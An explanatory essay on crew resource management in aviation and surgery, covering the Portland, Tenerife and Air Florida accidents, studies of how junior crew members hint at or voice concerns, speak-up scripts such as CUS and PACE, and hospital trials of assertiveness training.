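# Crew resource management and speaking up to senior people: evidence from aviation and surgery, and its use in AI safety organisations

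## What is crew resource management, and why was it invented?

Crew resource management (CRM) is training that teaches a crew to use everyone's knowledge to avoid, catch and limit errors. Airlines began to develop it for pilots around 1980 and later extended it to flight attendants, dispatchers and mechanics. Other professions, including medicine, have since copied it. The handbook *Crew Resource Management* gives a 1984 definition by John Lauber, a psychologist who served on the US accident investigation board: the use of all available resources (information, equipment and people) for safe and efficient flight. In practice the training is narrower than this definition and concentrates on how crew members brief, question and correct one another. Its best-known lesson, which airlines learned through accidents, is that a junior must be able to challenge a captain and the captain must be able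 to take the challenge in.

### United 173 and Tenerife

On the evening of 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people aboard was descending towards Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear dropped with a thump and a jolt. A corroded joint had failed, and the right main gear had fallen freely, disabling the switch for the cockpit's "gear down" light. The gear was down, but the captain held the aircraft at 5,000 feet for about an hour while the crew ran through the checks, spoke to the company's maintenance staff and prepared the cabin for a crash landing. The engines then ran out of fuel, and the aircraft crashed in a suburb six nautical miles from the airport. Ten people died, including the flight engineer.

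The aircraft had 13,334 pounds of fuel when it began holding and burned about 220 pounds a minute, so the crew had roughly an hour. Nobody in the cockpit worked this out aloud. The three men there were the captain, the first officer (the copilot, who was flying) and the flight engineer, who looked after the aircraft's systems. AVweb's *Close-Up*, a reprint of the accident report, quotes what they said about fuel and gives the times.

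Just before 17:47 the first officer asked the flight engineer how much fuel they had and was told 5,000 pounds. Two minutes later he asked the captain and got the same answer. At 17:50 the captain asked for landing data, assuming they would fly for another fifteen minutes and land with 3,000 or 4,000 pounds. The first officer asked, "Fifteen minutes?" The flight engineer said, "Not enough," and added that fifteen minutes would run them really low on fuel. A minute later the captain had the flight engineer tell the company that they would land with about 4,000 pounds.

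At 17:57, with 4,000 pounds of fuel left, the captain sent the flight engineer to check on the cabin. The engineer came back and reported at 18:02 "about three on the fuel and that's it". Three thousand pounds was enough for less than fourteen minutes of flight. The captain said okay and began discussing what the engineer should do with the fuel pumps if the landing gear collapsed on touchdown. The aircraft was then about five nautical miles from the airport and flying away from it, on a course the first officer had accepted from the controller without comment. Four minutes later the first officer announced that they were losing an engine. When the captain asked why, twice, the first officer answered that it was fuel.

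The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, concluded in *Aircraft Accident Report, United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) that the probable cause was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and respond to his crew's remarks about it. It attributed his inattention to his preoccupation with the landing gear. It also found that the other two flight crew members had contributed to the accident by failing either to grasp how critical the fuel state was or to get their concern across to him.

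That "either … or" matters because assertiveness training would not have saved the flight if the two men had not seen the danger. In that case, someone needed to calculate how many minutes of fuel remained. The investigators partly favoured this explanation, because they believed that a crew aware of its fuel state would have mentioned the time remaining. However, the first officer kept asking about fuel, and the engineer's "not enough" is hard to hear as anything but worry. It is unclear from the recording how much each man knew, but neither told the captain to land immediately until an engine had failed.

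United's operations manual already required crew members to advise the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practice. The NTSB observed that a captain's stature and management style may put subtle pressure on a crew to go along with him, so it asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, to have them teach "participative management" to captains and assertiveness to everyone else in the cockpit. In a reply dated 22 August 1979, reproduced in its *Accident Board Recommendations*, the FAA said it was preparing a bulletin to that effect.

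An accident twenty-one months earlier had raised the same concern. On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s, one from KLM and one from Pan Am, were on the same runway at Tenerife in drifting low cloud when the KLM captain began his take-off without clearance. The collision killed 583 people and remains the deadliest accident in aviation. The transcript in the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121* shows that the captain's crew challenged him twice. Shortly before the take-off the copilot told him to wait because they had no air traffic control clearance, and the captain agreed and had him ask for it. The controller then read out a route clearance, which is not permission to take off, and the captain opened the throttles while the copilot was still repeating it. As the aircraft gathered speed the flight engineer, who had just heard Pan Am on the radio, asked, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?"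 The captain answered with an emphatic yes. Neither the copilot nor the flight engineer objected again, and the aircraft collided about thirteen seconds later.

The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), from Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, lists that emphatic yes as one of four parts of the accident's fundamental cause. The investigators suggested that the captain's "great prestige" had perhaps made it hard for his colleagues to imagine him making so large an error. They were right to be cautious, because much else had gone wrong. The captain was close to a strict limit on his duty hours, visibility was changing by the minute, and two radio calls that might have stopped him overlapped and partly drowned each other out.

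Researchers have since named two things the cockpits had in common. *Speaking up* means telling someone of equal or higher rank about a perceived hazard or error, which the engineers on both flights did, but weakly. The *authority gradient* is the difference in standing between the leader and the rest of the team, and it is steep when the leader is hard to challenge.

### The 1979 workshop and the first courses

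NASA had been studying the causes of air transport accidents. Its researchers had watched eighteen crews fly a simulated trip from New York to London, and had seen them become absorbed in minor mechanical faults and fail to delegate or set priorities. In 1979 NASA brought researchers and airlines together in a workshop called *Resource Management on the Flightdeck*. According to *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999), the research presented there traced the human error in most air crashes to failures of communication, decision making and leadership, whereas airlines had built their training around flying skill. The workshop introduced the original name for training to address these failures, "cockpit resource management", and many of the airlines present left planning to set up courses.

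Robert Helmreich, the Texas psychologist who became the field's leading researcher, argued early on in a paper for NASA that a crew's response depends on personality and situation together, so the most useful information comes from watching a full crew on a full mission. The first courses took a different approach. United launched the first comprehensive US programme in 1981 with help from consultants who had trained corporate managers, and modelled it on the "Managerial Grid", a scheme by the psychologists Robert Blake and Jane Mouton in which managers diagnose their own style. Pilots did the same in an intensive seminar. They also acted out situations from line flying and had their performance judged by the other participants, according to a chapter in the essay collection *Crew Resource Management*.

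Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm sort the courses that followed into five generations, although the generations overlapped and airlines were still running second-generation courses when they wrote. The first generation, which included United's course, aimed to correct individuals, such as captains who were too authoritarian and juniors who were not assertive enough. It offered general advice on dealing with people but little on what to do in a cockpit, and many courses used exercises such as "Lost on the Moon", in which participants rank supplies for survival. Most pilots accepted the training, but some denounced it as "charm school" or as an attempt to manipulate their personalities.

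By 1986, when NASA held another workshop, courses such as Delta's had shifted their focus from the individual to the group, and "cockpit resource management" had become "crew resource management". Pilots now learned how to brief, how to keep track of what was happening around the aircraft, and how to break a chain of errors before it caused a crash. They complained less than before, though "synergy" became a standard example of the courses' jargon. In the early 1990s airlines extended the training to flight attendants, dispatchers and maintenance staff, who often trained jointly with pilots, and added modules on cockpit automation and on a new captain's role as leader. Helmreich and his co-authors approved of joint training but suspected that broadening the course had weakened its focus on error.

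The fourth generation of CRM began in 1990 with the Advanced Qualification Program of the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The programme let an airline design its own training if it gave every crew both CRM and simulator flights and integrated CRM into technical instruction. Several airlines also added particular behaviours to their checklists, so that calling out a concern or confirming a decision became a required step, whether or not a pilot felt assertive.

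### Avoid, trap, mitigate

By the late 1990s, Helmreich and colleagues had begun asking pilots what CRM was. A typical answer was "Training to make us work together better". The researchers agreed, but worried that pilots had forgotten why working together mattered. Their fifth generation of CRM restates its purpose as managing error. It starts from the premise, taken largely from the British psychologist James Reason, that people will always make errors, and it treats CRM as a set of countermeasures with three lines of defence. A crew tries to avoid an error, then to trap it before it takes effect, and finally to mitigate the consequences of any error that gets through.

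Their example is a wrong waypoint, a navigation point that a pilot enters into the flight computer, that would steer the aircraft into the ground. A careful briefing on the approach and its pitfalls, with each pilot verifying the other's entries, would probably avoid the mistake. If it happens anyway, a cross-check before anyone executes the entry should trap it. If the crew has already executed it, someone who keeps checking the aircraft's position and asks about it can still get the aircraft turned in time. Speaking up is part of all three lines of defence, and only its timing differs. At Portland, it failed to trap the error at 17:50, when fuel was low but ample for a landing, and by 18:07 it was too late to mitigate it.

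In a later chapter, *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues extended the model to threats from outside the crew, such as bad weather, high ground, a mechanical fault or a controller's mistake. They put observers on a little over 300 ordinary flight segments at three airlines between July 1997 and November 1998. Crews met at least one such threat on 72 per cent of the flights, with an average of 1.91 per flight and a maximum of eleven. Most of the threats were not serious, but the figures support the premise that crews have something to manage on most flights, and that a crew that saves the method for emergencies will be out of practice when one comes.

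An organisation that expects errors has to stop punishing people for admitting them, and the Texas group asked airlines not to punish errors, except for wilful violations. Pilots submitted nearly six thousand reports to American Airlines' confidential reporting scheme in two years. Within a single team, the equivalent is *psychological safety*, the shared belief that people will not be punished for raising a doubt or admitting an error.

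Helmreich and his co-authors were promoting the fifth generation of crew resource management, but acknowledged that its effect had not yet been tested. It is harder to tell whether any generation has reduced accidents, because airliners crash so rarely.

### What a crew goes through

The resulting course has a classroom part and a flying part. In the classroom, instructors use accidents like Portland to teach how fatigue, overload and emergencies degrade judgement. They have to overcome a good deal of professional pride. One pilot told a CRM seminar that checklists were "for the lame and weak", and in the Texas group's surveys most pilots said they made decisions as well in an emergency as on a normal flight.

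Then the whole crew flies a complete trip in a full-mission simulator, which airlines call line-oriented flight training. A fault occurs during the trip, and the crew has to deal with it while flying the aircraft and working together, without risk to their lives or licences. Afterwards the crew and an instructor review the flight in a debrief, where the useful questions tend to be who knew what and when they said it. Pilots repeat the training every year because airlines recognised early on that a single course would not be enough for a whole career.

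Evaluators assess the crew in a separate simulator session, judging its teamwork as well as its flying. Helmreich and colleagues had limited trust in these assessments, since a crew that coordinates well for an examiner may not do so on an ordinary flight. They preferred audits in which observers ride along on normal flights and the crew faces no penalty for what the observers see.

### Who decides

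CRM lets junior crew members question the captain's decisions, but the captain still makes them, except in the extreme case in which he does not respond at all. Under the United manual, a crew member who sees something unsafe should advise the captain "so that he is aware of and understands the particular situation" and can act. The NTSB's two remedies also leave the decision with the captain. Participative management obliges captains to seek information and listen to it, and assertiveness obliges juniors to supply it in words the captain cannot mistake. At Portland, the engineer could have said that they had fourteen minutes of fuel and had to turn in now. The captain could still have overruled him, but he would have had to reject an explicit warning.

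How readily a crew accepts this arrangement varies from country to country. *Power distance* is the Dutch social scientist Geert Hofstede's term for the degree to which a group or society accepts unequal power as normal. Helmreich and colleagues measured it among pilots of 22 nations by asking whether juniors should question their superiors and whether leaders should consult. Pilots from Morocco, the Philippines, Taiwan and Brazil scored highest, and those from Ireland, Denmark and Norway lowest, with Americans near the low end. These scores are averages of stated attitudes and do not show that one country's crews fly more safely than another's. They help to explain why American courses worked poorly abroad, where a lesson in assertiveness can sound like an instruction to be disrespectful.

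### From cockpits to hospitals

An operating theatre resembles a cockpit in that a surgeon leads, while an anaesthetist and nurses each see things the surgeon cannot. The Texas researchers also found that doctors were as unrealistic about their own abilities as pilots were. Anaesthetists were among the first to adopt the method, with simulator courses in the early 1990s. Surgical teams followed with what is usually called *team training*, which combines classroom teaching on communication and error with a briefing before the operation and a checklist that gives each team member a moment to speak, though the senior person still decides, as in the cockpit.

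Simulator training was harder for hospitals to adopt than classroom teaching. A flight simulator reproduces nearly everything a pilot does at work, whereas an operating team works on a living patient and seldom trains together as a full crew. Hospitals therefore relied more on seminars and checklists, and some bought the parts of CRM that were easiest to buy. Researchers had already found that, even among US airlines, a course borrowed from another carrier was less effective than one built around the airline's own operations. When companies applied cockpit courses "mindlessly" to maintenance staff, nuclear plants and refineries, the training began to lose its effect.

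## Why do junior members stay silent or only hint?

A first officer who doesn't correct a captain's mistake may not have seen it, may have seen it and said nothing, or may have hinted so softly that the captain took no notice. The difference mattered at Portland, and it matters for training. A pilot who missed the error needs better monitoring habits. If he saw it and kept quiet, he had some reason, and a course has to change that reason. If he hinted, he had already decided to speak and mostly needs better wording.

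Accident statistics tend to group these together. The best-known figures come from the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). Larger US airlines had 293 accidents between 1978 and 1990. The review covers the 37, including Portland, that the NTSB had investigated in depth and in which it had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. Investigators identified 302 errors, and in 31 of the accidents somebody had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error. In its original reports, the NTSB had cited nine in ten of those unchallenged errors as causing or contributing to the accident.

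By the NTSB's count, first officers made 54 of the 70 monitoring and challenging errors. These 54 errors made up 45 per cent of all first officers' errors. The error that most often went unchallenged was a captain's failure to take a necessary action, such as abandoning a landing approach. An omission is perhaps harder to challenge than an action because no event gives a colleague an obvious moment to object.

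The captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of the 37 accidents, although US crews routinely swap duties from one flight to the next. This may be because a first officer's mistakes get corrected and a captain's do not, or because captains keep the difficult flights for themselves. The accident figures alone are not enough to decide between these explanations. They also don't measure how often juniors keep quiet on ordinary flights, because the investigators chose only flights on which a crew had already gone wrong. "Monitoring and challenging" covers both the first officer who never looked at the altimeter and the one who looked but said nothing, and one has to go to the recordings to tell them apart.

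### Air Florida 90

On 13 January 1982 an Air Florida Boeing 737 took off from Washington National Airport in heavy snow, barely climbed, struck a bridge less than a mile from the runway and fell into the frozen Potomac. Seventy-four of the 79 people aboard died, along with four people in vehicles on the bridge. Snow had been falling on the aircraft since ground staff finished de-icing it about fifty minutes before take-off.

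The NTSB's *Air Florida, Inc. Boeing 737-222, N62AF Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982) traces part of the disaster to the anti-ice system being left off, a mistake neither pilot noticed. When the first officer read "anti-ice" from the checklist, the captain answered "off", and neither man questioned it. Ice then blocked the probes that feed the engine pressure gauges, which the pilots used to set take-off thrust. The gauges showed the target of 2.04 while the engines were producing only enough thrust for 1.70. The investigators calculated that with full thrust the aircraft would have climbed away even with snow on its wings.

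The first officer did notice other things, and what he did with them is the standard example of *mitigated speech*, a warning that the speaker softens into a hint, question or suggestion out of politeness or deference. Fischer, in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, a set of studies for NASA, several of them written with Judith Orasanu, provides a way to grade it. She ranks requests from the most direct to the least, with examples about a storm ahead:

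1. Command: "Turn 30° right."
2. Crew obligation: "I think we need to deviate right about now."
3. Crew suggestion: "Let's go around the weather."
4. Query: "Which direction would you like to deviate?"
5. Preference: "I think it would be wise to turn left or right."
6. Hint: "That return at 25 miles looks mean" (a return is an echo on the weather radar).

In two further classes, the speaker either announces an action of his own or asks permission for it. The table applies the scale to the first officer's remarks, taken from the NTSB's report, Fischer's account of the accident and AVweb's *CVR Transcript for the Crash of Air Florida Flight 90*.

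| Time | First officer's remark | Grade | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:49 | "See this difference in that left engine and right one?" | Hint | The captain agreed that he saw it |
| 15:53 | De-icing is "a losing battle" and gives "a false feeling of security" | Hint | More talk about de-icing |
| Before take-off | "Let's check those tops again since we've been sitting here awhile" | Crew suggestion | The captain thought they would get to go in a minute |
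| 15:58 | Should he do anything special for the slush on the runway? | Asking permission | The captain left it to him |
| 15:59:58 | "That don't seem right, does it?", then "that's not right" | Hint | "Yes it is, there's eighty" |
| 16:00:10 | "Naw, I don't think that's right" | Hint | No reply |
| About 16:00:20 | "Maybe it is" | Withdrawal | The captain called out 120 knots |
| 16:00:23 | "I don't know" | Ungraded | Eight seconds later they reached the speed beyond which they could no longer safely stop |

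The first officer's most direct remark about the snow was a proposal to check the wings again, which the captain deflected. During the take-off run he never proposed an action. Fischer's scale grades how clearly a speaker asks for something, so "That's not right" counts as a hint even though it is a flat contradiction, because it names a problem and leaves the remedy to the listener. "We need to stop" would have counted as a crew obligation statement. When the captain said "there's eighty", the aircraft could still have stopped in under 2,000 feet, even on an extremely slippery runway. The first officer did not have to know what was wrong, since the NTSB held that noticing a problem is reason enough to reject a take-off and work out the cause afterwards.

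But only the captain could reject the takeoff, and he kept his hand on the throttles so that he could. He plainly understood that the first officer had a doubt, because he contradicted it. The investigators thought he had attributed the odd reading to the cold, and they found no sign that he compared it with the other engine instruments, which would all have read low. So mitigated speech explains only part of this accident. The first officer was also unsure of himself, and about a quarter of an hour earlier he had reassured the captain that the wingtips would shed their snow by eighty knots.

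### How captains and first officers phrase a correction

To test whether first officers in general talk this way, Fischer and Orasanu gave eight short incident descriptions to 157 male pilots from three major US airlines, 69 of them captains and 88 first officers. In one, the other pilot is flying towards thunderstorms 25 miles ahead, and the pilots wrote down word for word what they would say to keep the aircraft out of the storms. Captains read about a first officer's mistakes, and first officers read the same stories with the captain at fault.

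Captains used commands three times as often as first officers, who used hints three times as often as captains. When pilots wrote about something they would do themselves, captains announced it 91 per cent of the time, while first officers asked permission in 57 per cent of cases.

Both captains and first officers were more direct when the risk was high. Commands rose from 47 per cent of captains' requests in low-risk incidents to 63 per cent in high-risk ones. First officers' direct requests (commands, crew obligation statements and suggestions combined) rose from 24 to 47 per cent, but hints were still their most common choice even then. In dangerous situations, first officers also seemed to hint more if the captain's error was embarrassing, such as missing an assigned altitude. That is worrying because a captain's worst errors are likely to be embarrassing.

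Rank mattered more than gender. Fischer gave the same task to 28 female pilots and compared them with men of similar experience. The women captains were more direct than the women first officers, by as much as one would expect from the men. Women gave reasons for their requests more often than men did.

Fischer and Orasanu studied written first reactions to imaginary events. A first officer whose hint gets no response may well say something plainer, but they say they did not test this. Their results do show how first officers tend to raise a concern at first, which matters a good deal on a take-off run that lasts less than a minute.

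Starting with a hint may be reasonable. In a follow-up study, 63 pilots at one airline imagined that they had just made the mistake in the story and rated on a nine-point scale how well various remarks would get them to correct it. Captains rated first officers' hints, preferences and crew obligation statements above first officers' commands. Pilots rated crew obligation statements above commands even in high-risk incidents, and they rated any remark higher if it came with a reason. However, the top score meant "highly appropriate to the problem while maintaining a positive crew climate" and the lowest meant tactless or excessive, so a rude remark that worked would have scored badly. Charlotte Linde's earlier analysis of crew conversations, which Fischer and Orasanu cite, found that captains were less likely to act on a first officer's suggestion when it was indirect, so captains may prefer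 hints but act on them less often.

### Saying nothing at all

Transcripts cannot capture concerns that crew members never voiced, so researchers have to ask about them. For *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 airline cockpit and cabin crew members about occasions when they could have spoken up. They reported staying silent on half of them, mainly because of fear of damaging a relationship, fear of punishment and operational pressure. Silence was most common among first officers and pursers (who lead the cabin crew), who work directly under a captain rather than at the bottom of the hierarchy. The reasons differed between groups, and Bienefeld and Grote concluded that one generic lesson in assertiveness would not suit everyone.

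The survey relies on memory, so the "half" refers only to occasions that respondents recognised and remembered. People may also remember a worry they kept to themselves more easily than one they mentioned in passing. The figure supports the claim that silence is common among trained crews, but it is not a measured rate per flight.

In a London School of Economics thesis, *The Behavioural Nature of Safety Voice* (2020), Noort criticised research on speaking up for relying on self-reports and accounts collected after the event. Noort's alternative was a laboratory task called "Walking the Plank", part of a programme of twelve experiments with 1,222 participants. People who say nothing count as silent only if they were worried, so the experiments assessed participants' concerns as well as their speech. Noort treated silence as a matter of degree, measured by how much a worried person said, so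 a hint can fall between complete silence and a clear warning. A laboratory volunteer risks little compared with a first officer who will fly with the same captain again, so experiments of this kind are better at showing what silence looks like than how often airline crews stay silent.

The same thesis examined cockpit recordings from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018 and found that crews spoke up frequently. Danger may explain the difference from the survey, since people on the recordings were often in obvious danger and Fischer's pilots became more direct as danger grew. The silent half in the survey presumably includes many matters that seemed minor at the time.

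More than thirty years of training have not ended this reluctance to speak up in dangerous situations, though. In a 2009 crash, a first officer did not press the captain about continuing an approach while they struggled with wing flaps that had extended unevenly. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB then asked for role-play or simulator exercises in which first officers practise voicing concerns and captains practise supporting them, a request similar to the one it had made after the Portland crash.

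### Is it worth speaking?

The reasons crew members give amount to a weighing of costs and benefits, which a simple formula can illustrate. It is a way of thinking about the choice and nobody has fitted it to data. A junior speaks up if

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the junior is right, q the chance that the senior will heed the warning, L the harm that heeding it would avert, and c the personal cost of speaking, such as a soured relationship or a reprimand.

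Suppose p is 0.3, L is 100 and c is 10. If the junior expects the captain to listen half the time (q = 0.5), the expected benefit of speaking up is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, which exceeds 10, so it is worth it. If the junior expects the captain to listen one time in five, the benefit is only 6, so it is not. The break-even value of q is one third. A junior with the same doubt and the same courage will therefore speak up to one captain and stay silent with another. A captain's manner can shift both q and c.

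The formula also shows why hinting is attractive. Suppose a successful warning is worth 30 to the junior. A plain warning that works half the time has an expected benefit of 15, so if it carries a penalty of 10, the junior ends up 5 ahead. A hint that works a quarter of the time has an expected benefit of 7.5, so if its penalty is only 2, the junior ends up 5.5 ahead. Hinting is slightly better for the junior, who alone bears the penalty for speaking, but it halves the protection for everyone else on board.

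But fear of the captain's displeasure cannot fully explain silence in a cockpit, because the junior would die in the same crash. If L is 10,000 and the other numbers stay the same, speaking up is worthwhile even if the captain listens only one time in a hundred. A first officer who still holds back either thinks he is very probably wrong or is not weighing the consequences at all.

The junior may have good grounds for doubting himself, since a captain's rank is some evidence of competence. Suppose the junior puts the chance of an error at 0.3, and the captain, whose judgement on such matters is right nine times in ten, replies that all is well. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an error falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63), or about 0.045. With L back at 100 and q at 0.5, the benefit of a second warning is only about 2, and a sensible junior doesn't give one. "Maybe it is", on the Air Florida flight,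 may have reflected this sort of reasoning rather than timidity. But the calculation assumes the captain has looked. If he is relying on habit, or on the junior's own lack of alarm, his "yes it is" adds almost no evidence, and a junior who gives it full weight discards the only independent check on board, his own judgement.

The formula also leaves out habit. The first officer had about thirty seconds between his first remark on the gauges and the decision speed, while he was also steering the aircraft down a slippery runway. People in that position mostly say what they are used to saying, which for first officers, on Fischer's evidence, is a hint. The formula also leaves out the burden a false alarm places on everyone else, and the chance that a junior who is wrong once will be listened to less afterwards.

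### National culture

How much a crew member risks by speaking up may depend partly on where they grew up. The usual evidence is that American courses were poorly received in countries that score high on Hofstede's index of power distance, such as China and many in Latin America. Helmreich and colleagues also consider other cultural differences. Many of these countries are collectivist, and pilots there may take more readily to lessons about teamwork than Americans, who may cling to the image of the lone flyer. Hofstede also scored countries on uncertainty avoidance, the need for rules and defined procedures. Greece and Korea score high, and Helmreich and colleagues thought pilots from such countries might accept CRM more readily if the course defined it as required behaviour. Americans score low and are laxer about standard procedures, which may partly explain why they often fail to complete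 checklists. Malaysian Airlines made national culture part of its own programme. All this evidence concerns how pilots received a course, and since borrowed courses had also disappointed inside the United States, some of the failure abroad may have had little to do with nationality.

Fischer and Orasanu tested the cultural explanation more directly by giving their eight incidents to 376 pilots from three European countries, in the pilots' own languages. European first officers were more likely than American ones to use commands, European captains were more likely than American ones to hint, and the gap between the ranks was widest among the Americans. The researchers had expected European first officers to be more deferential, because attitude surveys had found low power distance between American captains and first officers and a more hierarchical cockpit in Europe.

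Fischer and Orasanu suggest that the two methods measure different things. Agreeing that "crewmembers shouldn't question the captain" expresses a general view about what is proper, whereas their pilots had to write exactly what they would say to a particular captain about a particular storm. The written answers are closer to speaking in a real cockpit, though still not the same, and a country's average on an attitude scale looks like a poor guide to what one of its first officers will say.

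The European first officers did not behave alike either. When the risk rose, one group added more crew obligation statements to its usual hints, as the Americans did. Another hardly changed and kept hinting, and the third switched mainly to commands, much as a captain would. Differences this large within Europe make it hard to treat deference as a broad regional trait. The study provides little evidence about the countries with the highest power distance scores, where the cultural explanation ought to be strongest. But a crew need not come from such a country to hint or stay silent, since the first officer of Air Florida 90 and the crew at Portland were Americans, and the United States is near the low end of the scale.

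## What are juniors taught to say, and do they then say it?

First officers tend to start by hinting at a concern, which works only if the captain picks up the hint. Instructors therefore teach juniors scripts for raising concerns. Pilots and hospital staff learn much the same scripts, which start with a vague worry and end with a proposed action. Healthcare Improvement Scotland, which advises the Scottish health service, lists two of them, CUS and PACE, among its ideas for helping staff to speak up.

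### The scripts

The *five-part assertive statement* is the fullest. The flight engineer at Portland could have used it at 18:02, when three thousand pounds of fuel remained:

1. Get the person's attention: "Captain."
2. State the concern: "I'm worried about our fuel."
3. State the problem: "We have three thousand pounds, which is less than fourteen minutes."
4. Propose a solution: "We need to turn towards the airport and land now."
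5. Ask for agreement: "Do you agree?"

His words, "about three on the fuel and that's it", gave only half of the third part, because the captain still had to convert pounds of fuel into minutes of flying time. The closing question is easy to leave out, but it requires the captain to answer yes or no before he returns to what he was doing. TeamSTEPPS, the US government's teamwork course for hospitals, teaches a shorter version. *Intraoperative Tension Pneumothorax in a Trauma Patient*, a simulation case for trainee anaesthetists, describes it as concern, problem and solution, stated firmly and respectfully.

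*CUS* is even shorter, and its phrases get progressively stronger: "I'm **c**oncerned", "I'm **u**ncomfortable", "this is a **s**afety issue". The teaching case adds a last phrase, "Stop the line!", which comes from factories where any worker may halt production. Because the words are ordinary, they work as an alarm only if everyone involved has learned them. A surgeon who has never taken the course may hear "I'm uncomfortable" as a remark about the speaker's mood.

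*Advocacy with inquiry* suits a disagreement when there are a few minutes to talk. The speaker says what he sees and why it worries him, then asks how the other person sees it. A trainee anaesthetist might say, "His blood pressure has dropped twice since we gave that drug, and I'm worried about giving more. How are you thinking about it?" The question should be sincere, because the junior may be wrong. It also prompts the senior to explain his reasoning, which, unlike a bare "it's fine", usually shows whether he has looked at the problem. But a question leaves the matter open, and a hurried senior can answer it with reassurance.

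The *two-challenge rule* applies when none of this gets a response. A junior whose concern is ignored must state it again, and if that fails too, he must act or escalate. In a cockpit, acting means taking the controls, because either pilot can fly the aircraft. A nurse cannot take over an operation, so the hospital version ends with a call to someone else. In the teaching case, the trainee repeats the concern and makes sure the other person acknowledges hearing it. If that doesn't settle the matter, the trainee moves on to CUS, the chain of command or a supervisor.

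The rule is clearest when the senior says nothing, for example because a captain is ill or too absorbed to take anything in. It is much less clear when the captain answers but is wrong, as happened at Tenerife and on the Air Florida take-off run. A first officer who then took the controls would be overruling the person whose decision it was. A junior who has learned only to wait for an acknowledgement will stop before the concern has been dealt with.

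### An unstable approach, from first remark to takeover

*PACE* stands for probe, alert, challenge, emergency. Instructors call it graded assertiveness because the speaker becomes more direct at each step.

A jet should come in to land on a shallow slope at a steady speed. Airlines set a height, often 1,000 feet above the runway, by which the jet must be on that slope, near its landing speed and set up to land. If it isn't, the approach is *unstable*, and the crew should climb away and try again, which pilots call going around. Suppose the captain is flying, the landing speed is 135 knots, and the jet is flying at 165 knots and sinking at 1,400 feet a minute, about twice the normal rate. At that rate, it will reach the ground 64 seconds after passing 1,500 feet.

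| Height | Time left | Step | First officer | Captain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 feet | 64 seconds | Probe | "We're thirty knots fast. Are you happy with this?" | "It'll come back." |
| 1,000 feet | 43 seconds | Alert | "Captain, a thousand feet and we're not stable. Twenty-five fast, sinking at fourteen hundred." | No reply |
| 750 feet | 32 seconds | Challenge | "Captain, this is unsafe. We need to go around now." | No reply |
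| 500 feet | 21 seconds | Emergency | "I have control. Going around." | |

At 500 feet the first officer takes the controls, adds thrust and raises the nose. The two-challenge rule allows this because the captain has not responded to two challenges in a row.

On Fischer's scale of directness, the probe is a query and the challenge is a crew obligation statement, which pilots rated above a command. Under PACE, a first officer therefore starts roughly where he would have started anyway, but he must then escalate. The first officer of Air Florida 90 reached the alert three times but never the challenge.

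The four steps of the ladder also take 43 seconds in this example, and the Air Florida first officer had only about thirty. A junior with less time has to start higher up, and the script includes no rule for when to do so. The example is also easier than most, because the 1,000-foot limit is written down. A first officer who points to it is reporting a fact and reminding the captain of a company rule, whereas at Portland the engineer would have had to set his own judgement against the captain's about how long to go on checking the landing gear.

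### What a script can change

With a script, juniors don't have to search for words when they may also be flying the aircraft or holding a patient's airway open. A script also makes the challenge a duty of the role. If the company requires every first officer to call out an unstable approach, making the call doesn't imply an opinion of the captain. The captain then has less reason to resent it, and the first officer risks less by speaking up.

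A script doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed the error, and by itself it doesn't make the senior person more willing to listen. Researchers have tested scripts mainly in hospitals, by training some staff and then staging an error in front of them.

### Trials with staged errors

Raemer, Kolbe, Minehart and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, tested a fifty-minute workshop on 71 fully trained anaesthetists from five Boston institutions. It covered the reasons for speaking up, ways of phrasing a concern and a script, followed by role-play. Thirty-five of the anaesthetists took it before a simulated operation. The other 36 had a lesson on resuscitation before the simulation and took the workshop after it.

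*Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, by Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that registered the trial, describes three problems during the operation: the surgeon fell asleep, a nurse switched on a speakerphone when she shouldn't have, and a colleague ordered the wrong treatment for an air bubble in the patient's veins. Raemer and colleagues compared videos of the two groups and found no significant difference in how they spoke up in any of the three events. They concluded that teaching alone was ineffective.

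That conclusion is a little stronger than a trial of 71 people can support. With about 35 people in each group, a trial has a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement only if it is very large, such as a rise from 40 to 72 per cent in the share of people who speak up. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Waking a sleeping surgeon is also a poor test of deference, because it doesn't contradict any decision he has made. The wrong treatment order is a better test, and the workshop made no detectable difference there either.

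In the debriefings, the anaesthetists most often mentioned five hurdles to speaking up: uncertainty about the issue, stereotypes of others on the team, familiarity with the person, respect for experience, and expected repercussions. Familiarity was also among the five things that helped most, so knowing a colleague well seems to make it easier for some people to challenge them and harder for others. Having a script was also among the things that helped, although the people who had just learned one did no better.

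Oner, Fisher, Atallah and colleagues (2018) tested nurses on the ward in *Simulation-Based Education to Train Learners to "Speak Up" in the Clinical Environment*. They trained 34 maternity nurses in assertiveness, CUS and the two-challenge rule, while 36 others learned a method for handing patients over. Each nurse later found out about a patient with abnormal vital signs, in a staged case that she believed was real. Two raters who did not know which training she had received scored how far she spoke up on the five-point Pian-Smith scale. The nurses trained to speak up averaged 2.00 and the others 1.65, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.10).

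The effect of training differed between wards. Among postnatal nurses, who care for mothers after birth, the trained group scored 1.97 and the untrained group 1.25, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Among labour ward nurses, the trained group scored slightly lower than the untrained group, 2.06 against 2.29. Training seems to have brought postnatal nurses up to about the level that labour ward nurses had reached without it, perhaps because labour ward nurses had already learned to speak up in emergencies. It did not raise either group much beyond that level, and Oner and colleagues doubted that the gain mattered clinically.

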